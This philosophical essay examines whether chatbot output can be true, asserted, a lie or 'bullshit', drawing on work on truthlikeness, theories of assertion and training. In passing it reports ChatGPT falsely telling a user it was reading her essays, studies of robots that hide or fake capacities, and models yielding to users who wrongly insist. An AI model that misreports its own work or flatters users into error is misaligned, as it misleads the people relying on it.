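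When the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "hot" scores 2/3. The forecast allows four states, because it leaves rain and wind open. These states match the actual weather on three, two, two and one of the three features, an average of two. The table gives the scores of several forecasts for the same weather.

| Forecast | True or false | Features right in each allowed state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
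| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 3 | 1 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 3, 2 | 5/6 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 2 | 2/3 |
| Hot | True | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2/3 |
| Hot or rainy | True | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 11/18 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 0 | 0 |

The false statement "hot, rainy and still" scores as high as the true "hot" and higher than the true "hot or rainy", so a statement's score does not show whether it is true. The score also differs from a probability. "Hot or not hot" is certain to be true, but it gives no information about the weather and scores only 1/2. A chatbot that hedged every reply this way would never be wrong, but it would be of little use.

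The average also gives some odd results. "Hot or dry" is true and scores 0.50. "Hot, dry or windy" is true but less informative, yet it scores 0.52, because adding "windy" allows a state (cold, rainy and windy) with two features right. Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a rival measure under which a true statement never scores lower for being more informative. But it rates "cold, dry and still" as closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although the first only adds another mistake. No measure is generally accepted.

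### Miller's redescription

Miller raised a deeper problem for any measure that counts features. Weather can be called "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. If the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, it is also hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The number of features a cold forecast gets right can differ greatly between these two descriptions.

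| Forecast | Score | The same forecast in Miller's terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 2/3 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 1/3 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1/3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 0 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 2/3 |

The best and worst forecasts have swapped places. The scores of "hot", "hot and rainy" and "hot, rainy and still" do not change, because in hot weather "Minnesotan" amounts to "rainy" and "Arizonan" to "windy". In cold weather, "Minnesotan" amounts to "dry" and "Arizonan" to "still".

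The natural reply is that "rainy" describes a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" an artificial one. The complicated definition of "Minnesotan" doesn't show this, because someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is just as complicated. The defender of the measure has to say that some properties are more fundamental in nature than others, which many philosophers accept. Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. But then forecasters who use different vocabularies may have no common standard for comparing their results, which is a serious problem for someone who wanted to measure scientific progress.

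The choice of which features to count changes how the errors rank, but not which descriptions are true. All three forecasts are false in both vocabularies, and the correct description is true in both.

The same choice arises whenever somebody grades a chatbot's reply as mostly right. Suppose a reply about a medicine gives the correct name, maker, colour and purpose, but ten times the correct dose. Counting each claim equally gives it four out of five, but a patient would have good reason to give the dose more weight. Some questions have no useful scale for grading wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truthlikeness* treats a question as dividing the possibilities into complete answers, such as zero planets, one planet and so on. These answers have an obvious order, but possible capitals of Spain do not. One could rank the wrong capitals by their distance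 from Madrid, which would put Toledo ahead of Barcelona, but this would hardly help someone who needed to know the capital.

### Counting as true in training

Munn, Magee and Arora studied how developers make a language model produce more of what the developers count as true. Their example was InstructGPT, the OpenAI system from 2022 whose training set the pattern for ChatGPT. They argue that its training combined several theories of truth without choosing between them.

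Because a model favours what its training texts repeat, its output follows something like a consensus theory, which defines truth as what people agree on. In an earlier study that they cite, a model tended to answer with common names such as "America" when the correct answer was the rarer "Namibia". A model also favours text that fits with what came before, which they link to the coherence theory. When they gave InstructGPT the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it gave "mortal" a probability of 99.12 per cent as the continuation.

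Either kind of agreement can preserve an error. Munn and colleagues note that a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would produce text that places the earth at the centre of the universe.

The human ratings added two more notions of truth. OpenAI asked 40 English-speaking workers to judge which replies were the most helpful, truthful and harmless. Rewarding helpfulness resembles the pragmatic theory, on which a statement is true if it proves useful. When the workers drew on their knowledge that objects fall downwards or that unicorns do not exist, they were also comparing replies with the world, as a correspondence theory requires. They often disagreed with one another, but the training combined their judgements into a single system that sounds uniformly confident.

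A small experiment shows the effect of training on human ratings. Munn and colleagues gave the prompt "Two plus two equals" 100 times to GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size and allowed one word in reply. The larger GPT-3 models, which were not trained on ratings, got the sum wrong up to a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute this to George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which the Party can declare that two and two make five. Sums such as "one plus one" produced much less variation. Training on human ratings removed the error from all but one of the models. ChatGPT never made the error in their few informal trials, but it correctly answered "Five" when they asked what the Party announced in the novel.

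Munn and colleagues conclude that such systems construct particular versions of truth, which developers can adjust. Their experiment supports only the more modest conclusion that developers can adjust which sentence a model produces. This does not change what is true, since two plus two is four whatever the model outputs. The comparison with theories of truth is also loose in places. For example, one person who posts the same claim a thousand times adds a thousand examples to the data, but this is not agreement among a thousand people. The study does show that a rule for rewarding sentences can draw on frequency, usefulness and the raters' knowledge at once, and that these sometimes favour different answers.

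The study describes the methods of 2022, and training has changed considerably since then. *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, which dates from the time of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, describes further training for factual accuracy and for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It also distinguishes immediate answers from those that follow written reasoning. An immediate answer draws on documents that resemble the sources of correct answers in training, while written reasoning is more likely to determine the answer that follows it. On the checkable tasks that developers now use in post-training, an answer key or a program test replaces the rater's opinion used in InstructGPT. In use, a model can write code, run it, read the error message and revise it, which Reynolds counts as a live check. Munn and colleagues' claim that a model has no procedure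 for verification is therefore out of date for systems with such tools.

A test is usually a better guide to whether code works than a rater's impression, but the training program counts faulty code as correct if it passes the test.

Some researchers deliberately define "true" in terms of what a model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how to detect from a model's internal states which statements it treats as true, counts a statement φ as true for a model if

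P(φ | K) ≥ ζ

where K is the knowledge that the model acquired in training and ζ is a chosen threshold. The study puts this "true" in italics to distinguish it from the ordinary word. The distinction matters, since "The sun goes round the earth" would probably be true in italics for the model with only pre-1500 texts.

### Accuracy and truth

Developers usually report the quality of a model's answers as accuracy, the share that match a reference dataset. Computer scientists call the correct answers in such a dataset the ground truth, although people chose and wrote them. Some surveys use accuracy to define truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes truthfulness as a model's ability to represent information, facts and results accurately, without mentioning a speaker's beliefs.

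Li and colleagues argue that accuracy in this sense is not truth. The simplest reason is that the reference can be wrong or out of date. If someone takes a 1985 answer key that gives Bonn as the capital of West Germany and reuses it for a question about Germany today, a model loses marks for answering "Berlin". A reply can also mislead even when each part is accurate. An advertiser's chatbot might give the correct price and contents of one product but leave out a cheaper one that the user would have preferred. Every sentence in the reply would be true and match the reference, so the fault lies in what the reply leaves out.

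They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which better accuracy leads to more harm because users stop checking. A simple example shows that this is possible. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong and a wary user checks 95 per cent of the answers, so the user accepts about five errors. A better chatbot gets only ten wrong, but the user now trusts it, checks nothing and accepts all ten. A user who still checked more than half of the answers would accept fewer errors than before, and Li and colleagues do not establish that users generally cut back on checking as much as the paradox requires.

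Their account of why accuracy falls short is less convincing. They say that truth involves coherence, consensus and social context as well as correspondence with facts, and that greater accuracy only makes output more plausible. But a plain correspondence theory is enough to explain the Bonn example, because the answer key doesn't match the facts. Accuracy is a fallible measure of truth, but if careful people compiled the answer key and the test questions are new to the model, a higher score is good evidence that the model produces more true answers on that subject.

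### What "only truth-like" has to mean

Critics who say a chatbot's output is only truth-like cannot base that claim on closeness to the truth, because a statement can be both close to the truth and true, as "hot and rainy" is. The closest statement of all is the whole truth. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is as close as any answer to the question can be, because it is the correct answer. The critics also cannot base their claim only on the fact that a training process counts the output as true, since the process may have used a good answer key.

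The critics' argument depends on the claim that the output looks true. VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know-it-all know nothing* quotes a well-known version from the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who describe language models as designed to produce text that "looks truth-apt" without any concern for truth. "Truth-apt" is a slightly odd choice, since the philosophers presumably mean that the sentences look true. A truth-apt sentence is one that can be true or false, and if a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning, they really are truth-apt, including the false ones.

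But the Madrid sentence looks true and is true, so critics cannot justify the word "only" by its appearance. They must also claim that the system would produce whatever looked true, whether or not it was. That behavior is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A single sentence is not enough evidence of it, so someone would have to examine what the same system does when the true answer and the plausible one differ.

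## Whether a chatbot asserts anything

An actor who speaks a true line on stage doesn't tell anyone anything, and neither does a sound engineer who tests a microphone by saying, "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad," though she may well believe it. *Chatting with Bots*, by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, uses a case like this to show that asserting something takes more than saying a sentence one understands. If nobody asserts the chatbot's sentence about Madrid, the user has read something true without anyone telling it to her.

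### Four kinds of theory

Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four families, which define assertion by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that speakers take on. They did not apply the four to machines, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category. Dever is sympathetic to Peter Hanks's view that anyone who applies a property to a thing, as in calling Madrid a capital, has already committed themselves, which would leave little for a separate theory of assertion to explain. However, they predicted that philosophers would find the current theories too closely modelled on people and could broaden them to fit machines.

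Theories in the first family treat assertion as something like a game with rules. Philosophers disagree about what the rule is. The table shows how each of the five candidates on Cappelen and Dever's list applies to the Madrid sentence.

| Assert something only if... | Does the chatbot comply? |
|---|---|
| it is true | Yes |
| you have warrant for it | Yes, if a good record on such questions or a retrieved page counts as warrant |
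| you know it | Only if a chatbot can know things |
| you believe that you know it | Only if a chatbot can have beliefs about its own knowledge |
| you rationally believe that you know it | Only if it can also hold such beliefs rationally |

A speaker asserts something only if the rules of assertion apply to it. A parrot that utters a true sentence complies with the first rule but asserts nothing, because the rule doesn't apply to it, just as the rules of chess don't apply to a cat that pushes a pawn forward.

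Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, propose that the rules of assertion apply only to speakers whom others can sanction. For a speaker to be sanctionable, hearers must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots meet the first two conditions, because users can notice how reliable a chatbot is and post-training adjusts models in response to human ratings. But they doubt that anything can be bad for a chatbot unless it is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do either. They compare such chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but few people would say that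 it asserts the temperature or that its owner has punished it. On this view, a chatbot that outputs "Barcelona" has broken no rule of assertion, even if its company loses a customer as a result.

The second family concerns what an assertion does. In Robert Stalnaker's influential account, a speaker who asserts something proposes to add it to the common ground, which is roughly what everyone in the conversation accepts. The Madrid sentence seems to have this effect. If the user then asks "How many people live there?", the chatbot will give a figure for Madrid. But a road sign also changes what people believe, so an effect alone can't be enough. Some philosophers instead require that the utterance's function, roughly what it is there to do, be to produce true beliefs. Chatbots do fairly well by this standard. Developers train them to give informative answers, and people would presumably stop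 using them for facts if they seldom did.

In the third family of theories, whether a sentence is an assertion depends on what produced it. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would assert nothing, because no belief or intention produced the marks. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. A chatbot produces sentences by a calculation over tokens, which doesn't look much like such a decision.

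There is some evidence that the calculation involves states that resemble beliefs. In a 2024 study cited by Williams and Bayne, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that varied with whether an input statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A group led by Eric Todd found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states may play part of the role of intentions. Other researchers have urged caution about reading beliefs into such results. And a state that sets the model to name a capital still falls well short of the intention of Grice's guide, who wants a particular tourist to believe something.

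In the fourth family, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. On John MacFarlane's version, someone who asserts *p* is committed to withdrawing the assertion, in any later context, if *p* turns out to be untrue. Chatbots often produce a correction when a user points out a mistake, but a tendency to correct mistakes is different from a commitment to do so. A man who promises to repay a loan and forgets is still bound to repay it. If a user comes back after a month with proof that a reply was wrong, a chatbot with no record of the conversation has nothing to withdraw. It may also "withdraw" the Madrid sentence when a user wrongly insists on Barcelona, since training on human ratings can encourage agreement. So the chatbot has some of the behaviour that goes with a commitment, but it is hard to identify anyone who is bound by one, except perhaps the company.

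### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions should be taken seriously. Besides chatbots' function of informing people, they point to the different kinds of text chatbots produce, which include questions, warnings, recommendations and stories as well as apparent statements of fact. Researchers worry when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a short story that a user asked for, so they already seem to treat only some outputs as assertions. Chatbots also behave in many ways like people who assert things. A chatbot that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will produce reasons if the user asks why, and it will usually avoid contradicting that sentence in the next line.

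Williams and Bayne raise four objections to this. A chatbot may not understand its sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to track what the user thinks, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. They think both sides have strong arguments. They also doubt Cappelen and Dever's prediction that a better theory would make chatbots full asserters, since nobody has yet produced that theory and shown it to be better.

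Their solution comes from child development. A parent asks a toddler what she did today, she answers, "Zoo!", and the parent concludes that she went to the zoo. She may not have asserted this, since she may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and little sense of what her parent knows. Yet she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says, "We went to the zoo." Children acquire the abilities behind assertion gradually. A toddler may call a rhinoceros "dino", accept a correction and do better next time, long before she cares about a reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call a speaker at this stage a proto-asserter, by analogy with a child who can take a few unsteady steps but can't properly walk.

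They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, because the four objections show only that chatbots' abilities are incomplete. A model trained on text might partly understand "red" from how people use the word, as a blind person can, and many leading systems also process images and sound. The internal states that Marks and Tegmark studied resemble beliefs in some respects. Tests of whether models can reason about other people's thoughts have given uneven results, but children under three may also lack the more demanding abilities that some theories require. Chatbots mostly behave as the norms of assertion require, and they respond to some kinds of correction.

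Williams and Bayne acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because chatbots and toddlers have different mixtures of abilities. A chatbot can produce a page of reasons for thinking that Madrid is the capital, which no toddler could do, but it has never been to Madrid, whereas the toddler has been to the zoo. They deny that the self-calibrating thermometer is a proto-asserter, because it can't explain or defend a reading and has nothing like an abstract belief.

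Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea that a speech act can happen to a degree. A person has either placed a bet or not, and they think assertion works the same way. Williams and Bayne can reply that the ability to assert develops gradually even if each act is all or nothing, just as a child learns the rules of betting bit by bit. That is plausible, but "proto-assertion" describes what sort of speaker the chatbot is, and the user may still want to know whether anyone has told her that Madrid is the capital. There is a further difficulty if one of the missing conditions is strictly necessary. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that only something with interests can assert, a chatbot, which has none, cannot assert however good it is at giving reasons.

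### Quasi-assertion and respect for the hearer

Much of this debate concerns what the word "assertion" requires, and Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that such arguments miss the central issue. A defender of chatbots could concede that their output is only "quasi-assertion", because assertion requires belief and intention and chatbots have neither, but still hold that people get knowledge from it in the same way as from assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller make a similar point about airport announcements. If a member of staff who announces a gate change asserts that the gate has changed, why doesn't a computer that produces the same words? The message has the same purpose, and Freiman and Miller say that passengers learn from it in the same way.

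If they are right, a critic who wins the argument about belief has won only a dispute about a word. Almotahari therefore tries to show that the knowledge passes in a different way:

1. A cooperative speaker must have what he calls discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. A speaker can assert only if the speaker can pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of human assertion do.
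5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. Suppose a man at a railway station asks a lost stranger whether she needs help finding something. She says yes and begins to explain, but he replies that he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has failed her as a partner in the conversation. Almotahari argues that conversation resembles a contract in that when one person does their share of a cooperative task, the other owes the same in return, and someone who doesn't reciprocate is taking advantage.

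Almotahari uses this obligation to defend the second premise. A person who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is replying about Madrid. If the chatbot had discursive respect for him, he would owe it respect in return, so it has none. Almotahari suggests that the difference is vulnerability, because disrespect can make a person feel small but can't harm present chatbots in that way. He compares users who feel they should be polite to chatbots with video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

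The argument avoids a dispute about words, but it infers what chatbots lack from what users owe them, and that inference is open to doubt. By definition, discursive respect is a disposition to weigh the hearer's goal and act on it. A chatbot could perhaps have such a disposition and still be owed nothing, because nothing can hurt it. Almotahari allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return, so the obligation depends on more than whether one party respects the other. He explains this exception by the difference in ability between adult and child. A critic could say that the difference between a user and a machine also removes the obligation, though for another reason.

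Written assertion raises another problem. A reader who stops halfway through an encyclopedia entry on Madrid owes its author no apology, but the author has surely asserted that Madrid is Spain's capital. Almotahari can answer that he is describing the best cases of conversation and using "assertion" in a technical sense. He accepts that the everyday word covers a wider range of speech, including that of young children who can't yet cooperate in his sense. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears, and leaves room for saying that a chatbot asserts things in the everyday sense. He also allows that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot's output, perhaps as they do from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call.

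He then uses the conclusion to question whether language models understand truth. To understand what winning at chess is, a person must know that players ordinarily aim to win, not just how to sort final positions into wins and losses. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, Almotahari argues that understanding "true" likewise involves knowing how to use the difference between true and false sentences to guide what one asserts, for the hearer's benefit. A violinist with an injured hand can still know how to play a sonata, because the injury only stops her from using what she knows. A language model, he argues, lacks something it would need to have such knowledge at all. He presents this as a doubt that defenders of chatbots must answer, not as a proof. The doubt has the same weakness as the second premise, because a model that can take account of a user's goal without being owed anything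 might also know how to select true sentences for that user.

### Speaking for the company

If the chatbot isn't asserting anything, perhaps someone else is asserting something through it. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop to buy flour. She speaks the words, but her father is ultimately responsible for them. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. The daughter is the proxy, and her father, for whom she speaks, is the principal. The idea is attractive for chatbots because the company has the beliefs, intentions and interests that the software may lack.

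The Madrid reply, however, has no obvious principal. The father knows what he wants his daughter to ask for, but nobody at the chatbot company chose the Madrid sentence. Green and Michel describe a case that fits the proxy view better, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses every fine the system issues. A chatbot company could likewise endorse in advance everything its chatbot says, but a company that warns users about plausible-sounding falsehoods, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT, has hardly done so.

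Williams and Bayne also report a dilemma that Butlin and Viebahn raise for the proxy view. When a proxy merely reads from a script, the assertion belongs entirely to the principal. A spokesperson with more freedom has to work out what the principal would say, and in doing so makes her own assertions about what the principal thinks. A chatbot has far more freedom than a script reader. But if it resembles the spokesperson, it needs the same understanding and attitudes as an ordinary speaker, and the proxy view still faces the original objections. Chirag Arora's version of the view treats chatbots like script readers, and it also counts talking clocks as making proxy assertions. Williams and Bayne think this overlooks what is distinctive about chatbots.

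The dilemma is less serious for anyone who mainly wants to know who is responsible for the sentence. An employer can be responsible for what a spokesperson says without having written it, and a law could make a company responsible for its chatbot's replies even if the company asserted none of them. Proxy assertion is most convincing where an organisation has deployed a chatbot for a specific subject. An airline's chatbot that outputs the baggage allowance plausibly speaks for the airline. It is much less clear that a general chatbot that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" speaks for its maker, which has no special authority on Spanish geography.

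### Evidence and the judgement that something is true

The linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, give a different reason for denying that chatbots assert. They hold that a person who asserts a sentence must first make a veridicality judgement, a judgement about whether its content is true. Speakers reveal these judgements in their choice of words. "It is raining" expresses full commitment, "It must be raining" expresses a leaning that falls short of knowledge, and "It may be raining" means only that the speaker hasn't ruled rain out. This explains why it would be odd to say "It must be raining" while watching the rain fall, since the speaker then knows that it is raining.

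In their account, two kinds of material go into the judgement. Exogenous evidence comes from outside the speaker and bears on how things are, such as wet streets or a report from a reliable friend. Endogenous evidence comes from within and includes hopes, tastes, ideology and private beliefs. They express the strength of a judgement as

μ(*p* | C ∩ B)

where *p* is the content of the sentence, C is the outside content and B is the speaker's own beliefs and preferences. The closer the value is to 1, the more reliable the speaker takes the content to be. Two people can read the same report and trust it to different degrees because B differs between them.

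Giannakidou and Mari argue that ChatGPT has content from its texts but no B, and no connection with the world that would let it check this content. They say the only idea of truth it could have is whatever occurs most often in its data. It can therefore copy the wording of a human judgement without making one.

Giannakidou and Mari's point about the world is harder to maintain for a chatbot that searches. Suppose the program looks up Spain's constitution, finds in section 5 that Madrid is the capital, and bases its answer on that text. It hasn't seen Madrid, but Giannakidou and Mari count hearsay from a reliable source as evidence. In their example, someone who hears from such a source that Ariadne has read *War and Peace* can take it as true and pass it on. If a report can connect a person with the facts, a retrieved page could do something similar for a program. The program also need not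 give the most frequent answer in its training data, because a recent official page can outweigh thousands of older texts.

The rest of the objection concerns the source. Giannakidou and Mari say a rational person would hesitate to repeat the claim about Ariadne if it came from a habitual liar. A chatbot with search must likewise favour an official document over a joke website and write more cautiously when sources conflict. One could test this by giving it good, bad and conflicting pages and checking whether it uses "is", "must be" and "may be" where the evidence calls for them. Success would show that the wording responds to the quality of the evidence, which is an important part of a veridicality judgement. Giannakidou and Mari could still call it mimicry, but their case would have to depend on something other than the chatbot's lack of evidence.

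The missing B matters less for the Madrid sentence than they suggest, since they also say that private preferences play no role in plain factual cases. A speaker who hates Russian novels and wishes that Ariadne hadn't read one can still truthfully say that she has. Preferences matter for sentences such as "*War and Peace* is a masterpiece." The formula gives the same result if C and B stand for the possibilities left open by evidence and by preferences. A system with no preferences has none that rule out any possibilities, so C ∩ B is just C, and the evidence alone settles the value. A chatbot may therefore be poorly placed to assert that the duck is delicious but much better placed to assert that Madrid is the capital.

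They also appeal to Aristotle's *logos*, the capacity for language and reason together, and say that machines lack it by definition because they are inanimate. That can't persuade anyone who disagrees, because the two sides are partly disputing whether a machine could have this capacity.

### Why a falsehood is not yet a lie

On the usual definition, a person lies if she says something she believes to be false and intends to deceive someone by it. The sentence need not be false, so the boy who thought the answer was Barcelona and told his sister "Madrid" was lying. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak 2025) says that a lie implies knowledge of the truth and a deliberate departure from it. This is slightly too strong, because the boy only believed that he knew the truth. It is also debatable whether lying requires an intention to deceive, since some liars know that nobody will believe them.

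If an unlucky draw makes a chatbot output "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", the sentence is false, but the draw doesn't make it a lie. ChatGPT's reply to Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays is a harder case, because the reply was false, concerned the system's own activity, and could easily have deceived her. To show that it was a lie, someone would have to find a state in the system that amounts to believing it had not read the essays, and an intention to make her think otherwise. Research like Marks and Tegmark's might help establish the belief, by showing that a model represents a sentence as false while producing it. Establishing the intention would require evidence that the system produced the sentence in order to mislead her, and not because such sentences usually follow such questions.

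Giannakidou and Mari accept that ChatGPT can mislead people, for example when its sources are unreliable, but not that it can intend to. Rehak argues that people should complain to the organisations that run the systems, which do have interests and may know the truth. If a company trained its chatbot to output that a product was safe when its managers knew it wasn't, the managers would be lying to customers, whether or not the chatbot was asserting anything.

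Ordinary people may use the word "lie" differently from philosophers. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this with a preregistered experiment that compared judgements about a human and a robot. It had 399 participants, according to the preprint. The lies benefited nobody, unlike the helpful deceptions that some researchers have proposed for medicine and teaching. Participants judged whether the agent had lied, whether it had intended to deceive, whether it had actually deceived, and how much they blamed it.

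Kneer sensibly asked about lying and the intention to deceive separately. A participant who says that a robot lied but denies that it intended to deceive is using "lie" more loosely than the usual definition allows. One who also ascribes the intention is applying the ordinary concept in full. But either answer can only show what the participant thinks about robots, not whether a robot has intentions.

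Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports a different study, in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. The first kind included lying. In the second, the robot hid a capacity it had, and in the third, it appeared to have a capacity it lacked. The participants rated hiding a capacity as the most deceptive and approved of it least. ChatGPT's reply to Guinzburg resembles the third kind. People can evidently find a machine deceptive without first deciding whether it has a mind.

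### Stating only what comes with a certificate

Jülich (2026), in the proposal *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, asks what would entitle a machine to state something flatly, whether or not it can assert anything. He draws on L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism. Most mathematicians would say that the digit 7 either does or doesn't occur infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved which. Brouwer refused to assert even that without a proof of one side. Jülich doesn't adopt this view of truth, but he borrows the demand that a speaker be able to show the grounds for a claim.

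His rule is that in high-stakes matters, such as law, health and politics, a machine may assert or deny something only if it can supply a certificate. A certificate is a record of the grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. If the certificates support exactly one side, the machine may assert or deny the claim accordingly. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give the reason. "Undetermined" means that the machine is not entitled to assert or deny the claim, which may still be true or false. The machine cannot get round the rule by producing "It is likely that...", because readers may take that as a verdict too.

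Jülich works through an invented scandal in which a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt in awarding oil leases. Under the declared standard, corruption requires, among other things, that the secretary received a benefit worth at least $500,000 and received it in exchange for favourable terms. Suppose the evidence places the value between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit *u*, and the threshold is τ. The rule for this part of the claim is:

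- the value meets the threshold if ℓ ≥ τ,
- it falls short if *u* < τ,
- otherwise the matter is undetermined.

At first the records place the value between $300,000 and $800,000, a range that includes the $500,000 threshold, and nobody has found that the payments bought the leases. The chatbot must return "Undetermined", though an ordinary system might have combined the same evidence into a confident score. Later a congressional committee publishes documents and finds that the payments did buy the leases. The range narrows to $760,000 to $840,000, the other parts of the claim are also supported, and the chatbot may now state that the conduct meets the declared standard. A citizen can accept all this and still ask who chose $500,000 and why. Jülich regards this as a benefit because the certificate shows her exactly what to challenge, and he leaves the institutions that set the figure to defend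 it.

Jülich also proves a small result about systems that answer yes or no to every question in their scope. If such a system has a sound certificate for every answer, then the system and its certificates together form a procedure that decides all of those questions. If no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes answer without a certificate, treat a lack of proof as a reason to deny, drop the hard questions without saying so, or abstain. Jülich recommends abstaining.

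The Madrid question falls outside the proposal as written, since little usually depends on it, but applying the rule anyway shows how demanding it is. A chatbot that produced "Madrid is the capital of Spain" from its parameters alone would have no certificate, so it would have to return "Undetermined" to this easy question, however reliable it was on capitals. A chatbot with search would be in a better position, since Jülich notes that simple checks of records, such as looking something up in an official register, may need no elaborate numerical proof. A certificate for Madrid could consist of section 5 of the constitution, the date the program retrieved it, confirmation that the text is authentic and still in force, and a way for a reader to object.

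Something other than the model that produced the answer must check that section 5 of the constitution names Madrid. A link beneath the answer would not be enough, because a chatbot can cite a real and relevant document that doesn't support its sentence. The reply might change to "Madrid is the capital of Spain, under section 5 of the constitution." The user could then accept the sentence because of the constitution, without deciding whether the chatbot believes anything or has any respect for her. If Spain moved its capital to Seville, the old certificate would no longer support the answer, and the chatbot would need a new one before it could output "Seville".

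Users may not look at the certificates. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer. His proposal doesn't depend on every reader checking, since auditors and critics can do it for them. He leaves open the harder problem of how to pick out the separate claims in a chatbot's free-flowing text. A page about the history of Madrid may make fifty claims, and each would need its own grounds.

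## Whether language models are indifferent to truth

Jülich's certificates would matter most for a machine that had nothing else connecting its sentences to the facts. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT is such a machine. On their view it is indifferent to truth even when its sentences are true, so it bullshits as much when it names the capital of Spain as when it cites an article that doesn't exist. Their claim is partly conceptual, since it is unclear whether a program can be indifferent to anything, and partly about how language models work, which experiments bear on.

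### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

In his essay "On Bullshit" (1986, republished as a short book in 2005), Harry Frankfurt contrasts the bullshitter with the liar. A liar has to pay attention to what he thinks is true, because he wants to lead someone away from it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells the people of a town that they are what makes it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, since the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He also doesn't care whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere. He would be bullshitting even if what he said happened to be true.

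Fisher summarises Frankfurt's view of bullshitting in four conditions. The speaker is indifferent to whether her words are true, and also to what her audience believes. She intends to deceive the audience into thinking that she isn't bullshitting, and she can't be lying at the same time. The deception is about what she is doing, and need not be about the facts. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the debate, quotes Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise".

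Philosophers have offered counterexamples to all four conditions, and some of Frankfurt's own examples don't meet them. In one, Fania Pascal was ill and told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Hicks and colleagues doubt that she intended to deceive him about how much she knew of such a dog's feelings. They conclude that there is more than one kind of bullshit.

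### The argument about ChatGPT

Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as a student does who pads out an essay to seem well read. Otherwise it is soft bullshit, which includes the talk of someone who simply likes talking. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind runs roughly as follows:

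1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they match what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. So it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to truth.
5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and its output is at least soft bullshit.

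Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT will often be right. People are more accurate than chance, so a true sentence is often a likely continuation of a text. But good human bullshit also contains some truth, which helps make it convincing.

They also considered chatbots that consult a database or another program, and thought this would mostly make the output more convincing. A model writes a query the way it writes anything else, by producing text that looks suitable. In tests from 2023, GPT-4 often failed to put problems in a form that the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha could use. Those tests used an early connection between the two programs, so they are a poor guide to current chatbots.

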